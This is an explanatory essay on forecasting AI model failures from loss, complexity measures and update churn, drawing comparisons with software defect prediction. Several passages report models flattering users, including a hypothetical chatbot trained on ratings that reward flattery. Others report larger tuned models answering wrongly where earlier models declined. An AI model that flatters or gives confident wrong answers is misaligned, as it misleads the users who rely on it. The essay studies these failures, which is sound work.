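The usual measure of a language model's average error is its loss on text that it did not train on. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token (a short piece of text) that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average and one of 0.1 contributes 2.30, so a lower loss means better predictions.

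Scaling laws relate this loss to a model's size. With N for the number of parameters and plentiful training data, the usual form is

L = E + A / N^α

E is a floor on the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as a power of N. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4 and α at 0.34 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their full formula has a similar term for the amount of training data.

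| Parameters | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.04 | – |
| 10 billion | 1.85 | 0.19 |
| 100 billion | 1.76 | 0.09 |
| 1 trillion | 1.72 | 0.04 |

Each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by less than half as much as the one before. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found problems with the original fit and estimated the minimum loss to be closer to 1.82, but their curve had the same shape.

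This relationship has the opposite sign from Akiyama's. A person writes each line of a program, so more lines mean more chances for a mistake. Training sets a network's parameters, and a network with more of them can fit finer patterns in the data. A larger network also need not require more programming, since changing a few settings can take the same code from a billion parameters to a trillion.

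A parameter count is also harder to obtain and interpret than a line count. Leading companies often keep it secret. Many models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters process each token, so they have both a total parameter count and a smaller count of parameters used per token.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

As models get larger, their average loss can fall while their performance on a particular task gets worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and awarded prizes to 11. In one, the model had to end a well-known saying with a different word. Larger models had memorised the sayings better, so they were more likely to give the familiar ending.

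Several of these trends reversed in larger models. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on the same 11 tasks. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered. Extending the original curves to larger models would therefore have given wrong predictions for most of the tasks. The results are also poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which usually reason in writing before they answer and have had far more reinforcement learning.

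Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found a different exception in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, with avoidant meaning that the model declined or failed to address the question. The larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but also gave wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided. People who checked the answers often missed the mistakes.

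Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 questions right, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, while a large one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The large model is three times as accurate, but a user who believes every answer will be misled more often.

Size alone did not cause the change, since many of the larger models had also had more training to follow instructions, which can discourage them from declining to answer. Later results suggest that developers can reduce the problem through training. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Both models are now old, but they are newer than those Zhou and colleagues tested. o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-thinking-mini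 at nearly the same accuracy, a difference that a forecast based on accuracy or size would have missed.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether errors become more systematic as models grow. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the error into bias, which is the same from run to run, and variance, which comes from differences between runs. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

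incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. The effect of size varied by experiment. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but were equally or more incoherent on hard tasks.

Incoherence can rise even when a model has become less erratic overall. If bias² is 0.30 and variance is 0.10 in a small model, incoherence is 25%. If both are 0.05 in a larger model, incoherence is 50%, although the variance has halved and the total error has fallen from 0.40 to 0.10.

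The finding still makes prediction harder. Software failures are systematic, so each unit needs only one label, faulty or clean. A model may fail on a question in three runs out of ten, so the label has to be a failure rate, which takes many runs to estimate.

### Average loss and particular failures

Loss is easier to forecast than a specific failure, partly because it averages over so many tokens. Suppose a model should correct a user's mistake, but the probability it gives to the right token drops from 0.99 to 0.90 because it has learned to flatter. It now gets the correction wrong ten times as often, and the loss on that token rises by about 0.095. If one in a million test tokens is like this, average loss rises by about 0.0000001, which is too little to notice.

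Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger early models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat a user's opinion back to them, even though loss generally improves with size.

Training after the loss measurement can also change a model's behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining but does not depend on later reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The comparison uses scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

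| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3. The index is an average, so forecasting a single failure mode from loss could be even less accurate.

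### The change in OpenAI's loss trend

Even forecasts of loss go wrong when developers change their methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed using such measurements in shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

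Extending the old line from February to November 2026 would have forecast a fall of about 0.017, whereas the new line gives 0.117. A fall of 0.117 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct next token rose by about 12%.

If models had grown steadily under a fixed scaling law, progress would have slowed, because each tenfold increase in size gains less than the one before. The acceleration therefore suggests a burst of growth, better methods, or both. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it can't distinguish these causes. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute.

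One possible explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and caught up. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research along with more computing power. Measurement problems may also contribute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for an earlier change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, well before the bend in 2026, so it would not by itself explain the acceleration.

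*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that better methods shift the curve. Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, keeping the computing budget fixed. They measured performance on simple benchmarks because the training data differed. Better data improved performance as much as using 12 times the computation would have, and better model designs and training methods improved it as much as using 3.7 times the computation. A curve fitted to the 2019 models would therefore have greatly underestimated the performance of models trained on the same budget in 2025.

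Fitting a new curve to small, cheap models does not fully solve the problem. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that some improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs but work well in large ones. A developer testing at small scale could therefore underestimate or reject such an improvement.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes stayed on trend despite the faster fall in loss. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it would not reflect such a difference.

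## Complexity: program structure and measures of trained networks

One program can be much harder to get right than another of the same length. A file that lists 200 settings can run in only one way, while 200 lines of nested conditions can run in thousands. Software engineers have therefore measured the structure of code as well as its length since the 1970s. Researchers also compute complexity measures for trained neural networks, but expect them to predict failures for a different reason.

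### Counting paths and symbols in code

In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. To compute it, a tool draws the program as a graph, with a node for each block of instructions and an edge wherever one block can follow another. With E edges and N nodes, the complexity of a single function is

M = E − N + 2

Suppose a shop's function for calculating delivery charges makes two checks. The first sets the charge to zero for orders over $50 and to $4 for others. The second adds $10 for addresses abroad and nothing for domestic ones. The graph has seven nodes (two checks, two outcomes for each, and a final step that returns the charge) and eight edges, so M = 8 − 7 + 2 = 3. Counting the decisions and adding one gives the same answer.

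Two tests, a $60 domestic order and a $30 order from abroad, would run every instruction in this function, but neither covers a $60 order from abroad. If the shop meant to offer free delivery only on domestic orders, both tests would pass despite the fault. Each further decision adds combinations that the programmer or tester can overlook. McCabe recommended splitting any module with a complexity above 10.

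Maurice Halstead's measures count the symbols in code and ignore the paths through it. They distinguish operators, such as + and =, from operands, the names and numbers that operators act on. If a piece of code uses n distinct symbols and N symbols in total, its volume is N log₂ n. The line "total = price + price × tax" has three distinct operators, each used once, and four operands, three of them distinct, so its volume is 7 × log₂ 6, or about 18. Halstead's difficulty is half the number of distinct operators times the average number of uses of each distinct operand, here 1.5 × 4/3 = 2. Effort is volume times difficulty, here about 36. Funami and Halstead tested this kind of measure on Akiyama's nine modules.

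Menzies recalls heated debates in the 1990s about which code metrics were best. In a 2007 paper, Menzies, Greenwald and Frank tested about three dozen metrics on seven data sets and discarded those that did not improve the predictions. Only two or three metrics remained for each data set, and no single metric remained for most of the data sets. Menzies concludes that these metrics can be weak individually but strong together, and adds that process metrics may matter more. Longer code usually has more decisions and symbols, so each metric partly measures size.

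Menzies also mentions an older objection, that programmers can write the same functionality in different ways and get different measurements. The measurements can still be useful for code, because a convoluted version is harder for a person to write and check, so it may well contain more mistakes. The objection is more serious for neural networks, because nobody writes or reads their weights.

### Why complexity might matter in a trained network

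A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples instead of learning a pattern that also holds for new ones. The usual sign is the generalisation gap:

gap = error on unseen data − error on training data

If a model that sorts customer messages misclassifies 1% of its training messages and 9% of new ones, the gap is 8 percentage points. For these measures, "complexity" means roughly how much detail the network could have memorised, and a more complex network should have a larger gap.

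Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, allow such a measure to use the trained weights, the training procedure and the training data, but no held-out data. With held-out data, a developer could measure the error directly instead of forecasting it. Similarly, defect predictors may use only measurements taken before the release.

### Measures computed from weights and training data

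The weights of one layer form a table of numbers, the matrix W, which converts the layer's input into its output. The simplest complexity measures are norms, which express how large the weights are. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input:

‖W‖₂ = the largest value of ‖Wx‖ / ‖x‖

A matrix that triples its first input and leaves its second unchanged has a Frobenius norm of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, and a spectral norm of 3. A network with large norms can respond strongly to small differences between inputs, which may help it memorise individual examples. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. Of the three norms, it is the closest to McCabe's measure, though it depends on the strength of each path as well as the number of paths.

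The margin is a measure of how clearly the network separates the right answer from the others. For an input x with the correct label y,

margin = score of y − highest score of any other label

A network's margin on an example is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers. If a message is a complaint and the network scores "complaint" at 4.0 and "other" at 1.5, the margin is 2.5. A negative margin means the network answered wrongly. Jiang and colleagues summarise a network by the 10th percentile of its margins on the training data, which is less sensitive to unusual examples than the minimum. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) defines the margin geometrically, as the shortest distance from an example to the boundary where the network's answer changes.

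Sharpness refers to how badly the network does when its weights change slightly. If small changes ruin its answers, the weights had to be set very precisely, possibly to fit peculiarities of the training data. Jiang and colleagues find the largest change σ that keeps the training error at or below 10%, then compare it with the size of the weights:

complexity ≈ ‖w‖ / σ

With a norm of 50, a network scores 100 if it tolerates changes of 0.5 and 1,000 if it tolerates changes of only 0.05. σ describes changes in the most damaging direction for sharpness and random changes for PAC-Bayes measures.

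The name PAC-Bayes comes from a family of mathematical guarantees. The theorist chooses a spread of plausible weights before seeing the data (the prior) and another spread around the trained weights (the posterior). The expected gap is below a limit that rises with the distance between the two spreads. For simple bell-shaped spreads, the main term in that limit is the ratio above. For most modern networks, the limits are too loose to be useful, as when they guarantee only that the error will be below 100%, so researchers mostly test whether these quantities rank networks correctly.

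The power-law exponent describes the shape of a weight matrix rather than its size. From W one can compute a set of eigenvalues λ, each the square of the factor by which the matrix stretches inputs along one direction. In many well-trained networks, the density ρ of the larger eigenvalues roughly follows

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^−α

Eigenvalues ten times as large are 100 times as rare when α is 2, and 10,000 times as rare when α is 4. A low α therefore means strong directions are fairly common. The researchers who developed this approach interpret these directions as patterns learned from the data. Very large eigenvalues hardly occur in a matrix of random numbers.

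### Ranking thousands of networks by their gaps

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 small image classifiers. Their main set had 2,187 networks, one for every combination of seven training settings with three values each, including depth, width and learning rate. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01. If they had stopped after a fixed time, the loss would have predicted the generalization gap, and the comparison would have shown little about complexity.

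They scored the measures with Kendall's τ, which is based on whether the network with the higher complexity in each pair also has the larger gap. With no ties, τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect ordering scores 1. They also computed a second score, Ψ, by comparing only networks that differ in a single setting and then averaging over the settings. A measure that captured depth perfectly and nothing else would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of 0.11.

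| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral norms of the layers, combined | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The best measure in the table, a version of sharpness that changes large weights more than small ones, put about 74% of pairs in the right order. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which gave a τ of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487. Sharpness predicted the effect of one change about as well as this noisy ranking did, but was much worse at comparing networks that differed in several ways.

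Networks that scored as more complex on the measure based on spectral norms usually had smaller generalization gaps, the opposite of what the theory behind the measure suggests. A logistic regression model could still use the measure by giving it a negative coefficient. But Jiang and colleagues found that it mostly reflected the network's depth, which the developer already knows.

The margin did little better than guessing. Mouton also found that large margins often do not accompany good performance on new data. A revised margin measure, which searches for the boundary only in directions that reflect how the data vary, generally did better than the older margin measures and beat other recent complexity measures on a well-known benchmark.

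### Judging measures by their worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They compared networks that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, and called each comparison an environment. For each environment, they trained both networks ten times from different random starts, which gave 100 pairs. Altogether they evaluated 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs and discarded differences too small to distinguish from noise.

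Dziugaite and colleagues score each measure by its error in its worst environment. If a measure picks the right network from every pair in nine environments and the wrong one from every pair in a tenth, its average error is 10%, but its worst-case error is 100%. All 24 measures had a worst-case error of 100%, meaning each was wrong about every pair in at least one environment.

Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, though some based on Frobenius norms occasionally predicted the opposite for shallow, narrow networks. The effects of changes in depth were much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure did well for a change from three layers to four but failed completely for a change from four to five. For width, only 328 of 4,000 environments had differences large enough to assess, because the networks were already so large that extra width hardly mattered.

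Requiring success in every environment makes sense for the theory of why networks generalise that Dziugaite and colleagues want, but it is a harsh standard for a practical forecast. Software teams use defect predictors that are right only on average, because finding 12 faulty files among 40 inspected is better than finding four. A team inspecting 40 files benefits from that average, but a developer choosing between two training runs makes only one comparison. If that comparison falls in a bad environment, the measure will pick the wrong run every time, and the developer cannot tell this from the average score.

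The two studies' average results also differed on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of network depth, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than a coin flip. The networks in the later study did not use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, while most of those in the earlier study did. A measure's performance can thus depend on how the networks were trained, just as a defect predictor's depends on the practices of one project.

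### WeightWatcher and public models

Both studies trained their own networks and had the training data. A company that downloads a model often has neither the data nor a record of how the developers trained it. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, asked how well they could judge a model's quality from its weights alone. They analyzed hundreds of public models with WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that computes norms and power-law exponents for each layer.

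Their main measure combines shape and size. In each layer they multiply the exponent α by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, and then average over the L layers:

weighted alpha = (1/L) × Σ α log λ_max

In a series of 19 ResNet image classifiers, the rankings by weighted alpha and by published accuracy had a Kendall's τ of 0.89 in absolute value, compared with 0.79 for the spectral norm. Among five related ResNets, every measure reproduced the accuracy ranking perfectly. Models in such a series differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones are usually more accurate, so counting layers might have worked nearly as well.

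The wider analysis is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of models. Martin and colleagues summarized only 108 of more than 400 models, all from architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation between the measure and test error. Leaving out architectures with a negative correlation makes the measures look more reliable than they are.

A comparison of two early language models comes closer to detecting a fault. GPT and GPT2-small have the same architecture and number of layers, but GPT2-small had more and better training data. The norms ranked the models in the wrong order. The average log spectral norm was 1.72 for GPT and 2.54 for GPT2-small, so the worse model appeared simpler. Weighted alpha was also lower for GPT, at 7.01 against 9.62. The exponent alone was a better indicator. It reached about 12 in some layers of GPT but was at most 6 in every layer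 of GPT2-small.

Martin and colleagues call the unusually small norms in GPT "scale collapse" and recommend examining α and the norm separately when a model might be badly trained. The advice is sensible, but they developed it on models whose relative quality was already known. Someone with an unfamiliar model has to decide which of the two numbers to trust before knowing how good the model is.

### Simpson's paradox

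*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) explains why a norm can look like a good predictor in one study and a bad one in another. The paper examines about 150 image classifiers from a public contest on predicting generalisation. The organisers had grouped the models by depth and varied the training settings within each group.

In the following invented example, a lower norm is supposed to mean higher accuracy.

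| Layers | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | norm 9.0, accuracy 70% | norm 9.5, accuracy 72% | norm 10.0, accuracy 74% |
| 8 | norm 6.0, accuracy 78% | norm 6.5, accuracy 80% | norm 7.0, accuracy 82% |
| 12 | norm 3.0, accuracy 86% | norm 3.5, accuracy 88% | norm 4.0, accuracy 90% |

These nine networks form 36 pairs. The network with the lower norm is more accurate in all 27 pairs that differ in depth, but less accurate in all 9 pairs of equal depth. Choosing the network with the lower norm therefore gives the more accurate one in 75% of pairs. But a developer who has settled on eight layers and uses the norm to choose a run will pick run A, the least accurate of the three.

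A trend that reverses when the data are divided into groups is called Simpson's paradox. In the earlier example with class size, the number of links between classes carried no information within a size group. But here the norm does carry information within each group, in the opposite direction from the trend in the full data.

Martin and Mahoney found this pattern in one of the contest's two sets of models. Lower spectral norms went with higher accuracy over the whole set, but with lower accuracy among models of the same depth. The exponent α did the reverse, correlating with accuracy as expected within each depth but in the opposite direction over the whole set. Weighted alpha, which multiplies the two, did not show the paradox. Martin and Mahoney suggest that norms capture large changes in architecture while α captures finer differences in training.

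This supports the 2007 defect study's conclusion that combinations of metrics do better than single metrics. It also shows that a pooled score is appropriate for choosing among models of many sizes, but that choosing among runs of one design requires a score calculated within that design.

### Harmless changes that reverse a trend

Two networks can give identical outputs and still have very different weights. For example, a network with one unit might multiply a positive input by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by 20 and then by 0.3. Both multiply the input by 6, but the sum of the squared weights is 13 for the first and about 400 for the second. The second network will therefore score as far more complex on a measure that depends on this sum.

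The path norm avoids this problem because it depends on the product along each path, which is 6 in both networks. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, therefore chose it as a strong candidate and tested whether it was stable under ordinary changes to training. They trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing, and varied the learning rate and the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight updates.

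With one common optimiser, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the amount of data grew. With another, Adam, it was around 0.1 and changed direction as the data grew. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm to between 100,000 and a million for small data sets, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as the data grew. Test error hardly differed between the three versions. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis mislabelled a growing share of the training data, and the same cut in learning rate reversed the trend in the path norm.

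The path norm also kept changing after the network had stopped making mistakes on its training data. It fell slowly with the first optimiser and rose with Adam. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam was mostly making the weights larger, so a developer watching the norm during training could mistake the rise for growing complexity.

They also give a proof for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers that pass through them. In these networks, a suitable schedule of rising learning rates makes the weights grow enormously while the network computes exactly the same function at every step. Any measure that depends on weight size will then rise without any change in behaviour.

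PAC-Bayes measures were less sensitive to training settings, but the version that Zhang and Louis tested gave almost the same values for networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and the harder photographs of CIFAR-10, even though their error rates differed greatly. A measure that does not reflect such a difference is at least as bad for forecasting as an unstable one.

The favoured alternative estimates how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data. It ranked the three data sets correctly, and its estimates were close to the actual errors on simplified two-class versions. However, it depends on the architecture and data, not on the weights a particular run produced. Two runs with different optimisers therefore get the same score, so it cannot help a developer choose between them.

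### The case for weight-based measures

Zhang and Louis discuss several objections to their argument. One is that the optimiser affects how networks generalise, so a good measure should respond to it. They agree, but think the measure should not change if the network's predictions don't. Another is that newer versions of sharpness and margin already correct for scale. They reply that some of the corrected versions they tested still reversed their trends.

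A defect predictor fitted to one software project often does poorly on another, but it can still be useful to the first. Similarly, a measure of trained networks may be useful to a company that always trains with the same optimiser and schedule, even if the measure would behave differently under Adam. The company would have to check the measure again after changing its training recipe, and AI developers change their recipes often.

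The strongest argument for WeightWatcher is that it gives a result for every layer without needing data or running the model. Martin and colleagues examined a small image classifier before and after compression. Compression lowered its accuracy only from 91.45% to 91.02% but sharply changed the norms of two layers. The researchers argue that the tool can reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy. But the example includes no evidence that the compressed model later did something wrong because of those layers, so the unusual norms might be harmless.

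Recent work still uses the tool in this way. Prakash and Martin proposed its measurements in 2025 as indicators of generalisation that need little computation, and Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tested them on privacy leakage. Research centres that hold medical or other personal records need to check whether a model trained on them would leak information about individuals. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. The standard test needs a lot of computation because the tester has to train many similar "shadow" models for comparison (Preen and Smith used 64).

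They trained 44 small networks on each of two data sets, the CIFAR-10 images and a table of numbers called Volkert, and compared the attack's success with several measurements. One was the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm:

stable rank = ‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖₂²

For the small matrix that triples one input and leaves the other unchanged, the stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.1, because one direction dominates. If the matrix tripled both inputs, the stable rank would be 18/9 = 2. The stable rank is thus roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the layer's output.

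The stable rank of the weights predicted the attack's overall success better than the generalisation gap did. Its rank correlation with the attack's AUROC was 0.87 on the image data and 0.60 on the tabular data, compared with about 0.67 and 0.54 for the gap. On the image data, a regression with both the gap and the logarithm of the stable rank explained 82% of the variation between models, compared with 43% for the gap alone. The stable rank therefore added information to the gap, an obvious alternative predictor. Whether a measure adds information to an obvious alternative is also the comparison that matters in defect prediction.

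Much of stable rank's success here may be due to size. Preen and Smith note that larger matrices naturally have higher stable ranks, and that stable rank seems to act mainly as a proxy for the network's capacity. They also fitted the regressions to all 44 models without testing those regressions on new models, and they call the results suggestive.

The results differ for attacks that identify people while making few false accusations. Preen and Smith labelled a model high-risk if an attacker who wrongly accused one non-member in 1,000 could identify more than 15 members in 1,000. They calculated how well each measurement separated high-risk models from the others.

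| Measurement | AUROC, images | AUROC, table |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law exponent α | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Log α-norm (combines shape and size) | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Stable rank | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The stable rank was the best predictor of overall success, but it was worse than guessing on the table. The exponent was fairly consistent, and its AUROC of about 0.75 would be respectable for a defect predictor. A research centre with hundreds of models could use the exponent to decide which ones to run the full attack on first, though the evidence so far comes from small, simple networks and one type of attack.

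### From the generalisation gap to a particular failure

Apart from the privacy test, these studies assessed measures against the generalisation gap or accuracy on new data. A developer usually wants to predict more specific failures, such as a chatbot flattering its users or making tool calls that do not work.

A network can fail badly even when it performs equally well on training data and new data. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on answers that customers have rated, and the customers prefer flattery. The model flatters in 30% of its answers to the training questions and in 30% of its answers to new ones. It has generalised perfectly from ratings that rewarded the wrong behaviour. A low-complexity network might learn this habit more reliably, since "agree with the user" is a simple pattern.

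Like average loss, the gap hides rare failures. If a model misfiles every sarcastic complaint but these are only 1% of its messages, its error on new data rises by at most 1 percentage point. In the single-change comparisons of Jiang and colleagues, sharpness did about as well as the noisy ranking, which had noise of 2 points, so a model with this failure could easily rank above one without it.

Preen and Smith's results show that models that are better in general can be more prone to a particular failure. In their image networks, the rank correlation between test accuracy and the attack's overall success was 0.77, so the more accurate models tended to leak more. Models with lower values of α, which Martin and colleagues associate with better models, also tended to be more vulnerable to an attacker who makes few false accusations. A company that chose among these networks by accuracy or by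 α could therefore have chosen one of the leakier ones.

An ordinary logistic regression also cannot represent the range of α that users of WeightWatcher consider healthy. According to Preen and Smith, α should lie between 2 and 4, with lower values suggesting overfitting and higher values suggesting too little training. The regression gives each measurement one coefficient, so it can treat a high α as bad or a low α as bad, but not both. The engineer would have to replace α with its distance from the healthy range, or use a decision tree.

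To predict flattery from weights, a team would need to follow the defect-prediction procedure, with dozens of models as the units and each model's rate of flattery as the label. But once the team has a reliable set of questions for measuring flattery, it can use them to test any new model directly, probably with less effort than it took to build the predictor. Forecasts from weights make more sense for failures that take a lot of computation to test for, such as a privacy leak that requires 64 extra training runs to measure. Even then, the forecast gives one score for the whole model or for each layer, so the team would still have to find the inputs or neurons involved.

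## Churn: changed code and updated models

Most program releases are edited versions of an earlier release, and most new AI models replace an older one from the same developer. Churn is the amount of change between two versions. For code, it is the number of lines added, changed or deleted, and for a model, it is the share of answers that differ. Software engineers expect more defects where churn is higher, because every edit is another chance to make a mistake. A model's developer can check directly for answers that went from right to wrong by giving both versions the same questions, but only if someone knows the right answers.

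### Relative churn in Windows Server 2003

In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), Nagappan and Ball studied the changes between Microsoft's Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack, a bundle of updates. The service pack had about 45 million lines of code in 2,465 binaries (compiled program files). They tried to predict the number of defects per 1,000 lines in each binary.

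Their absolute measures were counts, such as lines changed, number of edits and weeks of editing, and the size of the binary. Their relative measures divided one count by another.

| Relative measure | Rank correlation with defect density |
|---|---|
| Lines added or changed / total lines | 0.88 |
| Files changed / total files | 0.87 |
| Lines deleted / total lines | 0.80 |
| Weeks of editing / total files | 0.73 |
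| Lines worked on / weeks of editing | 0.37 |
| Edits / files changed | 0.29 |
| Lines added or changed / lines deleted | 0.29 |
| Lines worked on / edits | 0.26 |

R², the share of the variation in defect density that a fitted model accounts for, was 0.052 for a regression on the absolute measures and 0.811 for one on the eight ratios. Nagappan and Ball also fitted a regression on the ratios to 1,645 of the binaries and used it to predict defect density in the other 820. Predicted and actual densities had a rank correlation of 0.93, but all the binaries came from the same service pack, so this did not test a forecast for a later release.

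Absolute churn predicted defect density poorly partly because density is a ratio. Suppose programmers introduce one defect for every 100 lines they change. If they change 500 lines in a binary of 1,000 lines, they add 5 defects, or 5 per 1,000 lines. If they change 1,000 lines in a binary of 100,000, they add 10 defects, or 0.1 per 1,000 lines. Absolute churn ranks the second binary as riskier because it gains more defects, even though it gains fewer per line. The low R² is therefore little evidence against using absolute churn to predict defect counts.

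Dividing by size can also create a correlation on its own. Suppose two binaries each have 100 changed lines and 2 defects, but one is 1,000 lines long and the other 10,000. Relative churn is 10% in the first and 1% in the second, and defect density is 2 and 0.2 per 1,000 lines. Both ratios are higher in the shorter binary, even though the two binaries have the same number of changed lines and defects. In the table, the four measures that divide by the size of the binary, in lines or files, have correlations of at least 0.73, while the other four reach 0.37 at most. If size explains most of this difference, a team could get much of the benefit by sorting binaries by length. Nagappan and Ball did not test how much churn would add to that ranking.

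### Scoring each change as it arrives

A developer who learns that a file is risky still has to find the risky part and someone who understands it. In Mozilla, as many as 155 developers had edited the same file. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), therefore scored the risk of individual changes instead of whole files. They used more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects.

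Their 14 measurements describe how widely a change is spread, its size, whether it fixes a bug, the history of the files it touches and the developer's experience. One measure of spread is entropy. With pₖ for the share of the changed lines that are in file k, and n for the number of files,

entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ n

A change of 32 lines spread evenly over four files has an entropy of 1. If 29 of the lines are in one file and the other three files have one each, the entropy is about 0.30. A developer making an evenly spread change has more places to keep track of.

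The models averaged 68% accuracy and 64% recall. Kamei and colleagues also measured review effort by the number of modified lines. With 20% of the effort needed to review every change, a team following the predictions would find 35% of the defect-inducing changes, compared with about 20% if it picked changes at random.

In the open-source projects, changes were riskier if they touched many files or fixed an earlier bug, and less risky if nobody had edited the files recently. In the commercial projects, widely spread changes were more likely to introduce a defect, but spread predicted lower risk in models that accounted for review effort. This is probably because these changes are also larger, so reviewers find fewer bad changes per line they read.

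Bludau and Pretschner, in *Rethinking Effort Awareness*, argue that such evaluations overstate performance because they ignore the order of events. A reviewer has to decide about each change soon after it arrives and can't wait to rank a whole year's changes. Zeng and colleagues (2021) found that a logistic regression using only the number of added lines generally did better than deep-learning predictors of risky changes.

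### Why a training update can alter unrelated answers

Suppose a programmer edits the function that calculates a shop's delivery charges. The edit can affect the checkout page, which calls the function, and anything that uses the resulting total. A page that uses neither the function nor the total will run as before. Tools can trace these dependencies to show a tester where to look, though a large program may have many places to check.

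A neural network has no such boundaries, because every input passes through largely the same weights. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and g is the average gradient over the batch, a small training step with learning rate η changes the loss on that example by roughly

change in loss on example i ≈ −η × (g · gᵢ)

The dot product g · gᵢ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If it is negative, the step increases the loss on that example.

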